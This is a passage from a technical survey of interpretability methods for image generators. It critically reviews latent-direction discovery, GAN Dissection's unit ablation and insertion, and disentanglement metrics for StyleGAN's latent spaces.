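A contrastive loss rewards high cosine similarity between the changes the same edit makes in different images, and penalises similarity between the changes different edits make. An edit can be a fixed direction, or a small network can compute a different direction for each latent code. In BigGAN, training on pictures of one bird species gave directions for zoom, rotation and background removal. Another direction made the bird sit on a branch, and made bulldogs sit down or stand up when applied to them. *DiffEx* (2025) notes that other researchers have since applied the contrastive approach to diffusion models.

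Yüksel and colleagues showed the BigGAN edits to 100 people and report that 82% of the directions were semantically meaningful. That figure seems to count "maybe" answers as well as "yes". The average participant said "yes" for fewer than half of the directions (about 14, with "maybe" for 10 and "no" for 6).

### A large or recognisable change can still be meaningless

None of these objectives refers to anything a person would want to change. A preference for large changes can miss attributes such as eyeglasses in Progressive GAN. Recognisability is also an unreliable guide to interpretability. In the GAN for anime faces, the reconstructor identified the coordinate axes 89% of the time, but the assessors found none of them interpretable.

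Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) found a milder version of the same gap in medical images. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, they applied Voynov and Babenko's method to generators trained on chest scans and tried two reconstructors. With 100 directions in their GAN, one reconstructor identified 95% of the directions and the other 93%, but the second produced more directions that were easy to interpret. They write that the reconstructor's accuracy "only partially describes interpretability".

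A person names the directions after they are found. For the chest scans, the first author, who has no formal training in reading medical images, labelled eight directions, including rotation, thickness and breast size. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that a more experienced evaluator might have found more interesting ones. Voynov and Babenko reviewed their directions by hand and marked the most interesting, which took about ten minutes for 128 directions.

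Such a search makes success look more common than it is. An 18-layer StyleGAN has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so the first 100 GANSpace components give 17,100 possible edits. Someone who looks through many of them will probably find a few that appear clean, but a figure with only those few doesn't show how typical they are. This matters less to an artist who needs one good slider than to a researcher who wants to know how the generator's latent code is organised.

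People name a direction after what they notice in the images they look at, so its effect can also be narrower than the name suggests. Härkönen and colleagues labelled one edit "wrinkles" because it aged adult faces, but it had almost no effect on children. Their makeup edit did little or nothing to male faces. They attribute such gaps to biases the GAN has learned, and regard their method as a way to discover those biases.

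Later comparisons have mostly found these directions more entangled than the original examples suggest:

- *Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs* (2021) found that SeFa's zoom direction for cars also changed their orientation.
- *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) examined the top ten directions of GANSpace and of SeFa, and reports that edits to gender, age or eyeglasses often changed the background or position as well.
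- Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found GANSpace's edits varied and of high quality, but sometimes highly entangled. Replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates instead of merely uncorrelated ones, gave better results.
- *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) found that the gender directions of GANSpace and SeFa also changed age, while the age directions of SeFa and LatentCLR also changed gender.

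All four papers propose an alternative or an improvement, so their authors had some incentive to find faults. Still, the papers' findings agree with one another and with what Härkönen and colleagues reported about their own method, GANSpace. GANSpace remains a standard reference, and *LatentGandr* (2026) presents it as a way to find meaningful edits in StyleGAN.

### Starting from people's descriptions

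Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, involve people much earlier. They show people what many directions do, ask for descriptions in ordinary language, and use the words to compute new directions. They use a BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, and four of its categories: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets).

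They first needed directions to show. Random ones tend to change too much at once, so they searched for directions that leave a chosen layer nearly unchanged. For a code z and layer ℓ, with G_ℓ standing for the generator up to that layer, they minimise

‖G_ℓ(z + d) − G_ℓ(z)‖², subject to ‖d‖ = 1

SeFa maximizes the change in a layer, whereas this objective minimizes it, so that a step leaves that level of the picture mostly unchanged. Directions chosen for different layers must also be perpendicular. The researchers found 20 directions for each of 64 codes, or 1,280 in total, and applied each one in all four categories. Paid online workers saw the picture before and after each change and described the main differences, which gave 5,120 descriptions.

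After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once. Among the frequent terms, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", 32% were objects such as "tree", and 20% concerned geometry, such as "angle". Most descriptions used several terms, so the next step was to separate them. Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They admit that this is a simplification, since red hair and red brick are different colours. The assumption turns the problem into a linear regression:

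minimise ‖ME − D‖² + 100‖E‖²

Each row of M represents one description, with a 1 for every word in it. The matching row of D is the direction the worker described, and each row of E is the unknown direction for one word. If "snow" and "cold" often appear together, the regression distinguishes them using the descriptions that contain only one of them. The second term keeps rarely used words from getting large, unreliable vectors.

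Schwettmann and colleagues tested the result by showing workers a new picture with four edited versions and asking which version matched a given word. One version used the direction for that word and the other three used directions for other words, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Within the same category of scene, workers chose correctly 66% of the time, and they did better than chance on 94% of the concepts. Among the most frequent terms, accuracy was 79% for attributes, 64% for objects and 47% for geometry. Accuracy was 100% for "blue" in lake scenes but only 13% for "table" in kitchens.

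Average accuracy fell to 39% when the direction came from one category and the picture from another. The paper describes this as recognition "a majority of the time", but 39% is less than half, though still above chance. Some transfers worked, including snow in a medina, a combination that was absent from the generator's training data. For pairs of concepts, such as purple and people, Schwettmann and colleagues averaged the two directions, and workers picked the right picture 44% of the time.

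They also compared their starting directions with random ones and with GANSpace's, collecting 6,000 descriptions for each set. The descriptions of their own directions used 3,156 distinct words, compared with 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for random ones. They then used a language model to measure how similar in meaning the descriptions of each direction were. The score was 0.393 for their directions, 0.375 for random ones and 0.343 for GANSpace's, so by this measure people agreed less about what GANSpace's principal components did than about what random directions did. The comparison is a little unfair to GANSpace because it used 600 components, many of them probably minor, from three layers, rather than the hand-picked edits for which the method is known.

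A vocabulary built this way can contain only changes that appeared in the 1,280 starting directions and that the workers thought worth mentioning. The four-way test also does little to detect side effects. A "snow" direction that also removed a cottage's windows would still pass, as long as none of the other three pictures looked snowier.

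## Do single GAN units stand for objects, and can they add or remove them?

Units allow more local control than directions in Z or W. DCGAN's developers made an early attempt to use this in 2015. They marked 52 windows in generated bedrooms and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish activations inside the windows from those outside. When they dropped the 200 feature maps with positive weights, the generator mostly left out the windows or replaced them with doors and mirrors.

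*GAN Dissection* made the search systematic. Bau and colleagues first looked for units whose activity coincided with an object in the picture. They then forced units off and on, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared.

### Matching units with objects

The first step is the intersection-over-union test from the first section, which measures the overlap between the area where a unit is strongly active and the area a segmentation network labels as a given object, such as trees.

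Suppose the unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the trees cover 600, and 250 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 250 = 750 pixels, so the intersection over union is 250/750, or about 0.33. Dividing by the union keeps a unit from scoring well just by being active everywhere. In a 256 × 256 picture, the mask of such a unit would cover all 600 tree pixels, but the unit would score only 600/65,536, or about 0.01.

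Because the score depends on the threshold, Bau and colleagues choose the threshold for each pair of unit and object that maximises I/H on a separate set of pictures. I is the mutual information between the two masks, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is their joint entropy, or the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

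A unit counts as matching an object if its score exceeds 0.05 and its mask is right for more than 75% of pixels. This standard is lenient, because two masks of equal size reach 0.05 when they share just under 10% of their area, and for a small object, even an empty mask would be right for more than 75% of pixels. The best units score far higher. One for sofas in a living-room generator scored 0.29.

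The generators were Progressive GANs trained on photographs of scenes such as living rooms, kitchens and churches. In a living-room model with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object. Units for objects and their parts were concentrated in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onward most units matched materials, edges or colours. The units matched objects that suited the scene, such as stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools in the kitchen generator. The conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. The training photographs had no labels for these objects.

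In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a follow-up to *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier had the most object units. This difference from GAN generators is understandable because a classifier turns pixels into a category, while a generator ends with pixels.

The follow-up also counted units in a kitchen generator. In the fifth layer, which had the widest range of matches, 67 of the 512 units had a match: 19 matched whole objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. The scores are not comparable with those from 2018, because Bau and colleagues now set each unit's threshold so that its mask covered the most active 1% of all pixels. If an object covers 10% of all pixels, such a mask can score at most 0.10, even if it lies entirely on the object.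 They therefore counted any score above 0.04 as a match.

### Do people agree with the labels?

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe what each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room GAN highlighted. Each unit received five to nine descriptions of one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The other 311 units (61%) had no agreed name.

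The automatic method found a match for 154 of the 201 units. In 104 cases it gave the same word as the workers, and most of its other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". When workers rated the 154 automatic labels, a majority accepted 149 of the labels as accurate.

Bau and colleagues say the five labels were rejected because workers and the program judged the units from different sets of pictures. Workers saw the 20 pictures in which a unit was most active, while the program used 1,000. One unit highlighted mostly sofas in the top 20 but mostly ceilings in the larger sample. The paper counts all five labels as failures of the automatic method, but "ceiling" is arguably the better name for that unit. People who name a unit from its strongest examples may misjudge what it usually does.

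For the remaining 47 units, people agreed on a name but the program found no confident match. One of these units was active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures. The segmentation network could label 336 kinds of object, 29 parts and 25 materials, but not such bars. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that the network has no label for it.

The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report in the follow-up that its own intersection over union averages only 0.23 for objects. It did especially badly on distorted pictures from an older bedroom GAN, labeling parts of the bedrooms as sky and buildings. Leaving out the units most active in unrealistic pictures removed these false labels.

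### Choosing a set of units to switch off and on

The second step measures influence. For a set of units U and an object c, the average causal effect is

δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i and x_a are again the pictures with U inserted and ablated, and s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere. E averages over pictures and locations. If trees cover 15% of the tested area with U inserted and 3% with U ablated, the effect is 0.12. To compare rare objects with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide the effect by the share of the area that the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 8%, the normalised effect is 0.12/0.08 = 1.5.

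They found that most objects depend on more than one unit, so they needed to find sets. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to test. Instead, they give each unit u a strength α_u between 0 and 1 and adjust all 512 strengths together. At the chosen locations, the unit's activation r_u becomes

- with partial ablation: (1 − α_u)r_u
- with partial insertion: α_u k_u + (1 − α_u)r_u

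The constant k_u is the unit's average activation where the object is present. A strength α_u of 0 leaves the unit's activation r_u unchanged, while a strength of 1 sets it to 0 for ablation or to k_u for insertion. With r_u = 2, k_u = 6 and α_u = 0.5, ablation gives 1 and insertion gives 4.

The optimisation then looks for the strengths that minimise

−δ(α) + λ‖α‖

The first term favours strengths that make a large difference to the object. The second penalises large strengths, so units that contribute little should end up with strengths close to zero. The strengths start in proportion to the units' scores from the first step, and gradient descent then adjusts them over random codes and locations.

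Most locations would give the optimisation no useful signal about a rare object such as a door, because no setting of the units produces a door in the sky. Bau and colleagues therefore draw half of the locations from places where the object is present and half from places where it is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer were set to its k_u. After the optimisation, they keep the 20 units with the highest strengths.

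Gradient descent may miss the best set of units, especially since it starts from the units that correlate with the object. The same segmentation network guides the search and measures the result, so a set could score well partly because the network mislabels the altered images. The example pictures suggest this is not the main effect, since the trees visibly disappear.

### Some objects are hard to remove

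Bau and colleagues tested a generator of conference-room images by switching off a different set of 20 units for each of five kinds of object. They then counted the pixels of each kind that disappeared in 1,000 random pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The result also depended on the scene. In conference rooms, windows were easy to remove, but tables and chairs were hard. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes, the generator drew smaller windows or replaced them with similar-looking objects, such as paintings.

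Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. For example, conference rooms have chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. Common objects may also simply depend on more units. In the living-room generator, 65 units in one layer matched sofas, so turning off 20 would leave most of them on. Both explanations could be true, since a generator that draws an object in nearly every picture may use more units for it. Turning off larger sets of chair units would help to tell the two explanations apart, if the rest of the room stayed intact.

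In the follow-up, Bau and colleagues skipped the optimisation and chose the 20 units with the highest intersection over union for trees. Switching these off in a church generator removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 random images. The visible parts of buildings stayed the same, and new walls and windows appeared where trees had blocked the view.

They take this as strong evidence that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. However, the later layers are convolutional, so each location draws on its neighbours, and these layers may have filled the gap from the surrounding building only after the trees were removed. We can't tell from the edited pictures alone which happened.

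### Doors appear in walls but not in the sky

To add a door, Bau and colleagues chose one location in the 8 × 8 feature map of the church generator's fourth layer. At that location, they set 20 units to the average activations they have where a door is present. Each location corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished picture.

The same 20 values produced different doors on different buildings, each with a size, orientation and material that suited its wall. If there was already a door nearby, the intervention sometimes enlarged it. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The follow-up tested every location of the map in 10,000 pictures, setting each unit to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time. Doors were again nearly impossible to add in trees or sky, and were especially easy to add on top of an existing window.

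Activating door units is therefore not enough by itself to produce a door. The other 492 units at that location still have the activations that would normally produce sky, and the later layers use all 512. To find where the door was lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the intervention changed each later layer, relative to that layer's usual activations. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. These measurements show where the difference appears but don't explain it, and Bau and colleagues list how later layers suppress a door in the sky as an open question.

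Editing one object can also change a related part of the picture. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe a kitchen generator in which adding windows to a wall also added reflections to shiny tabletops. They reversed this link by changing the weights of one layer, using 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, so that adding windows made the reflections dimmer. By a strict definition, the window units are entangled because they change the table as well as the wall, but an edit without the reflections would look less realistic.

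The follow-up turned these controls into a painting program. The user picks an object, such as a dome, and brushes over part of the picture, and the program switches on the dome's 20 units there. In one example, a dome replaced a church's steeple and the generator adjusted the surrounding details to fit. Users cannot paint this way with style channels, though some channels have local effects. Researchers have since steered the features of diffusion models inside a mask.

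### Units that cause visual errors

Some units are active where a picture has visible errors. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures in which each of the 512 units in one layer was most active, and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units whose pictures had visible errors. In their examples, switching these units off removed the errors and left the rest of the picture intact.

They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID means more realistic pictures. They also asked people which version looked more realistic.

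| Units switched off | FID | How often people preferred the edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 units with visible errors | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control is useful because it shows that switching off 20 random units doesn't improve the pictures. But the FID comparison used 10,000 pictures chosen because the 20 faulty units were highly active in them. The improvement should be smaller on randomly chosen pictures, many of which presumably have no such errors. The paper's claim that this simple change beats state-of-the-art GANs therefore goes beyond the evidence.

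The exact figures are also uncertain, because they differ between reports of the same work. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which summarizes the work, reports a drop in FID from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%. The relative improvement in FID is about the same, at 39% in this summary and 37% in the other report.

An automatic search found only 10 of the 20 units that Bau and colleagues had picked by eye. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated it most, and then selected the 20 units with the worst values.

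### Are single units the right place to look?

Even a unit with a clear label may account for only some examples of its object. The follow-up tested a unit in the kitchen generator that matched parts of windows, using 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without. The unit's peak activation predicted which group a picture belonged to with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

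Sets of units have limits too. The photographs used to train a StyleGAN2 for churches included some with watermarks, and the generator learned to reproduce watermark-like text. In the rewriting paper, Bau and colleagues marked this text in ten generated pictures, found the 60 units that correlated with it most, and compared switching units off with a small change to the weights. They counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

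| Change to the generator | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

Switching off all 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the change to the weights left them mostly intact. It works on a single layer, which multiplies the vector of activations k at each location by a weight matrix W. Bau and colleagues replace W with W + Λdᵀ, where Λ and d are vectors. The product then changes by

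(W + Λdᵀ)k − Wk = Λ(dᵀk)

If k has no component along d, dᵀk is zero and nothing changes. The vector d is C⁻¹k*, where k* is the activation vector at a watermark and C records how activations vary together across many pictures. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns that are common elsewhere, so the edit mostly affects watermarks. Since d can have a nonzero entry for every unit, the edit responds to a general direction in activation space instead of a few individual units.

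This suggests that a direction can isolate a watermark better than a set of units can, but the two methods were not compared on quite equal terms. Ablation can only set activations to zero, whereas the change to the weights can also alter what the layer produces in place of the watermark. In addition, the optimisation's target was a picture that unit ablation had already cleaned.

Other evidence also suggests that information about objects is spread over combinations of units. *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) shows that a linear transformation of a GAN's feature maps is enough to recover which object is where in the picture. According to *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022), the method enlarges the feature maps to the same size, stacks them, and computes one weighted sum per kind of object at each location. An object can therefore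 be easy to read from the feature maps even if no single unit matches it well. But the weights are fitted to predict where objects are, and changing the activations along them might not change the object.

Attempts to switch off individual neurons in diffusion models have met similar difficulties. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) studied the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, through which the prompt influences the picture. They set the 14 neurons they had identified for "Dog" to zero, but the model still generated dogs. Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. They suspect that information about dogs is spread across the whole network and that the Van Gogh neurons also serve other concepts. Their evidence is example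 pictures rather than counts, and they use it to argue for their own method, which retrains the model and reselects the neurons at every step.

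## Which of StyleGAN's latent spaces separates attributes best?

In published comparisons, StyleGAN's S space separates attributes best, followed by W and then Z. S consists of style channels, which can be tested individually, as units can. But the score used for this ranking favours S, because it measures how well attributes line up with single coordinates. Edits in S also look the least natural when someone fits a code directly to a real photograph.

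### Path length and linear separability

Karras and colleagues devised two scores to test their argument that W should be less entangled than Z. Perceptual path length measures how abruptly the picture changes as a code moves from one random point to another. In an entangled space, features that neither picture has may appear halfway between them. For a random position t along the path, the score is the average of

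d(image at t, image at t + ε) / ε², with ε = 0.0001

Here d is a distance between two images, computed from the activations of an image-recognition network and fitted to people's judgements of similarity. For small steps, d grows with the square of the step size ε, so the formula divides by ε². The path is a straight line in W and an arc in Z, where codes are normalised.

Linear separability measures how well flat boundaries separate latent codes by attribute. For each of 40 CelebA attributes, Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with a classifier, and dropped the half with the least confident labels. They fitted a linear support vector machine to the remaining codes and computed H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains about the label Y when we know which side of the boundary, X, the code is on. The score is exp(ΣH), where the sum runs over all 40 attributes, and it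 equals 1 if every boundary separates its codes perfectly. Lower is better for both scores.

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with a mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with a mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, without a mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

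The second and third rows give the most direct comparison because they cover two spaces of the same generator. Adding a mapping network made Z far more entangled, but W was less entangled than Z had been without the network. This fits the argument that Z can be arbitrarily entangled as long as the network can separate the attributes in W.

Path length also depends on features of the generator that have little to do with attributes. A style-based generator scored 446.2 in W without separate noise inputs, worse than the traditional generator in Z, and 200.5 with them. Without noise inputs, the generator has to derive random details, such as the placement of single hairs, from the code, so these details probably change along the path too. A short path also doesn't guarantee that attributes are separated, since the path length would be zero if the code had no effect on the image.

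Separability is measured one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show whether two attributes can be changed independently. If old age and grey hair had exactly the same boundary in W, both could be perfectly separable, but any step across that boundary would change both.

### Scoring single coordinates with DCI

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, known together as DCI. Disentanglement is high if each latent dimension is informative about at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one dimension. Informativeness measures how accurately the whole latent code predicts the attributes.

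To compute them, one trains a model to predict every attribute from the code and records how important each dimension was to each prediction. Let R_ij be the importance of dimension i for attribute j, and let K be the number of attributes. The disentanglement of dimension i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij, where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_j R_ij

With four attributes, a dimension scores 1 if it matters for only one of them, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four. The score for the whole space is an average of the D_i that gives more weight to dimensions that matter more. Completeness uses the same calculation with dimensions and attributes exchanged.

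Eastwood and Williams designed the framework for data whose true attributes are known. Face photographs don't come with known attributes, so Wu and colleagues used 40 classifiers trained on CelebA to label them. They generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and kept the 31 attributes for which more than 5% of faces were positive and more than 5% negative. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces with the most positive scores and the 2% with the most negative, half for training and half for testing.

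They ran a second experiment for W+, because ordinary generated images use the same w in every layer. They made each W+ code by joining 18 independently drawn w vectors, one per layer. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use.

| Images | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 31 attributes | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
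| Ordinary, 31 attributes | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary, 31 attributes | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mixed codes, 25 attributes | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mixed codes, 25 attributes | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The scores are comparable only within each experiment. The score for S dropped from 0.75 to 0.63 when the images and attributes changed, so the matching scores of 0.54 for W and W+ don't show that those two spaces are equally disentangled.

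With 31 attributes, a space would score 0.31 under this formula if each dimension mattered equally for about 11 attributes, 0.54 if for about five, and 0.75 if for between two and three. The real importances are certainly less even, but S is evidently still some way from having one attribute per channel.

Completeness is slightly biased towards larger spaces, because the logarithm's base is the number of dimensions. An attribute shared equally by 15 dimensions would score 0.57 in W, which has 512 dimensions, and 0.70 in S, which has 9,088. This bias accounts for some of the difference between W and S, though S's actual score of 0.87 is higher than 0.70.

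Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, repeated the test on StyleGAN3, a later version designed to stop textures such as hair from sticking to fixed positions while the face moves. For a generator trained on aligned faces, disentanglement was 0.37 in Z, 0.47 in W and 0.89 in S. W was more entangled than in StyleGAN2, but S was again the best space. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the paper shares three authors with *StyleSpace Analysis* and uses the same kind of classifiers.

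Alaluf and colleagues did not report scores for W+ because they found that faces made from mixed codes were so unnatural that the classifiers' scores became unreliable. The earlier comparison between W+ and S used the same kind of mixed codes, so its results may also be unreliable.

### Why one style channel acts more narrowly than one coordinate of W

Each layer computes its style values as Aw + b, so a step along one coordinate of W can change all 9,088 style values in the network. A step along one coordinate of W+ changes the values in a single layer, often several hundred, and a step along one coordinate of S changes only one value. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason single coordinates of S are less entangled.

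We should also expect low DCI scores for W even if it contains clean directions, because its axes are largely arbitrary. If we rotated every w by a matrix R and replaced each layer's A with AR⁻¹, the generator would produce exactly the same pictures, since AR⁻¹Rw = Aw. Path length and separability in W would also stay the same, but every coordinate would now be a mixture of the old ones, so the DCI scores would probably change. Each axis of S, by contrast, belongs to a particular feature map. InterFaceGAN and GANSpace look for directions that mix many coordinates of W, and DCI doesn't test those directions.

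DCI also measures how well latent codes predict attributes, without testing how changing a style channel affects the image. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020), DCI belongs to a family of scores that build a matrix relating codes to attributes and then reduce it to one number. In ordinary generated images, all 9,088 style values come from the same 512 numbers, so many channels must be correlated, and a channel may predict smiling even if changing it doesn't produce a smile.

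### Finding channels that act on one region

Wu and colleagues therefore also changed channels directly. To find ones with local effects, they computed gradient maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture would respond to a tiny change in one channel. The procedure is:

1. Generate a picture and compute a 32 × 32 gradient map for every style channel.
2. Use a segmentation network to divide the picture into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes.
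3. For each channel and region, mark the strongest part of the gradient map, choosing the threshold so that the marked area is as large as the region.
4. Divide the overlap between the marked area and the region by the square of the region's size.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 pictures, and call a channel local if the same region comes out on top in most of them, at least twice as often as any other.

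Squaring the region's size in step 4 favours small regions. If 15 of a mouth's 20 cells overlap, the score is 15/400, or 0.0375. If 150 of the hair's 200 cells overlap, the share of overlapping cells is the same, but the score is 150/40,000, or 0.00375. Wu and colleagues reason that a close match with a small region is better evidence of a precise effect.

| Generator | Channels tested | Local channels | Most common regions |
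|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes, hair |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows, wheels |

Most local channels were in the middle layers. In the face generator, separate channels controlled whether the ears were visible, what shape they had and whether they had earrings. In other examples, channels changed two features of the same region independently.

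Not every local channel controls an attribute that a person would name. Wu and colleagues examined the 20 most local channels in each of nine regions of the face and decided by their own judgment which were meaningful. Across all nine regions, they found 37 of the top 45 channels meaningful (82%), 62 of the top 90 (69%) and 103 of the top 180 (57%). Because the share falls further down the ranking, the 1,871 local channels can't all be assumed to be useful controls. Some of the meaningful channels also duplicate each other, for example by changing the size of the lips. In the bedroom generator, more than 90% of channels weren't local.

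### Finding a channel from a few examples

A user who wants to change a particular attribute can start from pictures that have it. For each example picture, Wu and colleagues take the style value s of every channel and compute how far it is from the average over all generated pictures:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all generated pictures. They then rank the channels by

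θ = |mean of δ| / standard deviation of δ

with both taken over the examples. If three people with grey hair have δ values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in one channel, θ is 2.0/0.1 = 20. Values of 0, 2 and 4 in another channel have the same mean but give a θ of only 1. The ranking thus favours channels that are unusual in the same way in every example.

This is similar to subtracting one mean from another, except that each channel gets its own score and the user needs no negative examples. Wu and colleagues estimate that InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples. To test their own method, they drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, and counted a set as successful if a known control was among the five highest-ranked channels. With 20 examples and the search limited to channels local to the right region, the success rate was above 92%. But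 all three attributes were already known to have a single-channel control, so the test doesn't show how often a search for a new attribute would succeed.

The larger test used 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes. Wu and colleagues examined the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye and found at least one disentangled control for 16 attributes, including smiling, eyeglasses, bangs and gender. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel worked as a control.

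Wu and colleagues found no channel for the other ten attributes: "young", brown hair, straight hair, big lips, a big nose, high cheekbones, chubbiness, bags under the eyes, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. They point out that many of these occur together with other attributes in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling. "Young" seems to have no channel of its own because age shows in several features. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses have separate channels, so making a face younger means changing several channels.

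Some of the ten failures were due to the search method, since gradient maps had already revealed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows. But the count of 16 is somewhat generous, because black and blond hair share one channel, the control for hats changes a hat's size, and the results table marks the earring channel as entangled with gender. Wu and colleagues had also excluded 14 of CelebA's 40 attributes before the search because they were too rare, too subjective or too close to the average face.

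*Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) suggests that the method also works on other animals. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 on two species of macaque. Most of the available photographs showed neutral faces, so they animated still photographs with movements from computer graphics and real videos. They then looked for channels related to opening the mouth and closing the eyes.

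They sorted the expressions by hand, for example putting screams and yawns in the group with open mouths and blinks in the group without. For each channel, they subtracted the average θ over the expressions without the movement from the average θ over those with it, and kept the top five channels. The average values of these channels separated open mouths from closed ones across 20 animals, and changing them opened or closed the mouth in an example picture. Another five channels did the same for the eyes.

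The evidence is mostly visual, and Igaue and colleagues report neither DCI nor Attribute Dependency, a score for side effects that is described below. The result is also weaker than single-channel control because it uses five channels together. Many of the expressions came from a small set of driving videos, so the channels might partly reflect how the animation software moves a mouth rather than how macaques move theirs.

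### Attribute Dependency: measuring what else an edit changes

Attribute Dependency scores an edit instead of a space. Wu and colleagues introduced it to compare single style channels with directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. They started with images that showed little of the target attribute, such as grey hair, and moved each code until the target classifier's score changed by a set amount. They then measured how much the scores for all other attributes changed.

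The scores are logits, the classifier's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Probabilities would hide some changes, because a face with light lipstick and one with heavy lipstick may both score close to 100%. To make attributes comparable, Wu and colleagues divide each change by that attribute's standard deviation σ over many generated pictures. Here is an invented example for an edit that adds grey hair:

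| Other attribute | Change in logit | σ | Change / σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Smiling | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.20 |
| Lipstick | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Mean Attribute Dependency averages the last column, and the maximum version takes its largest entry. The mean is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.18 without the signs but only 0.05 with them, because the decrease in smiling partly cancels out the increase in glasses.

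The formula printed in *StyleSpace Analysis* has no absolute-value bars in either the main text or the appendix, but Wu and colleagues probably did take absolute values. They refer to the "magnitude of change" in the appendix, and their experiment includes a control group of nearly identical pictures to show how much the classifiers' outputs fluctuate on their own. If the changes were signed, these fluctuations would mostly cancel out, and the control would show little. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version of the formula.

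Wu and colleagues tested edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick on 3,000 pictures. For all three attributes and at every edit strength, a single style channel had lower mean and maximum Attribute Dependency than the directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. The single channels also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face recognition network.

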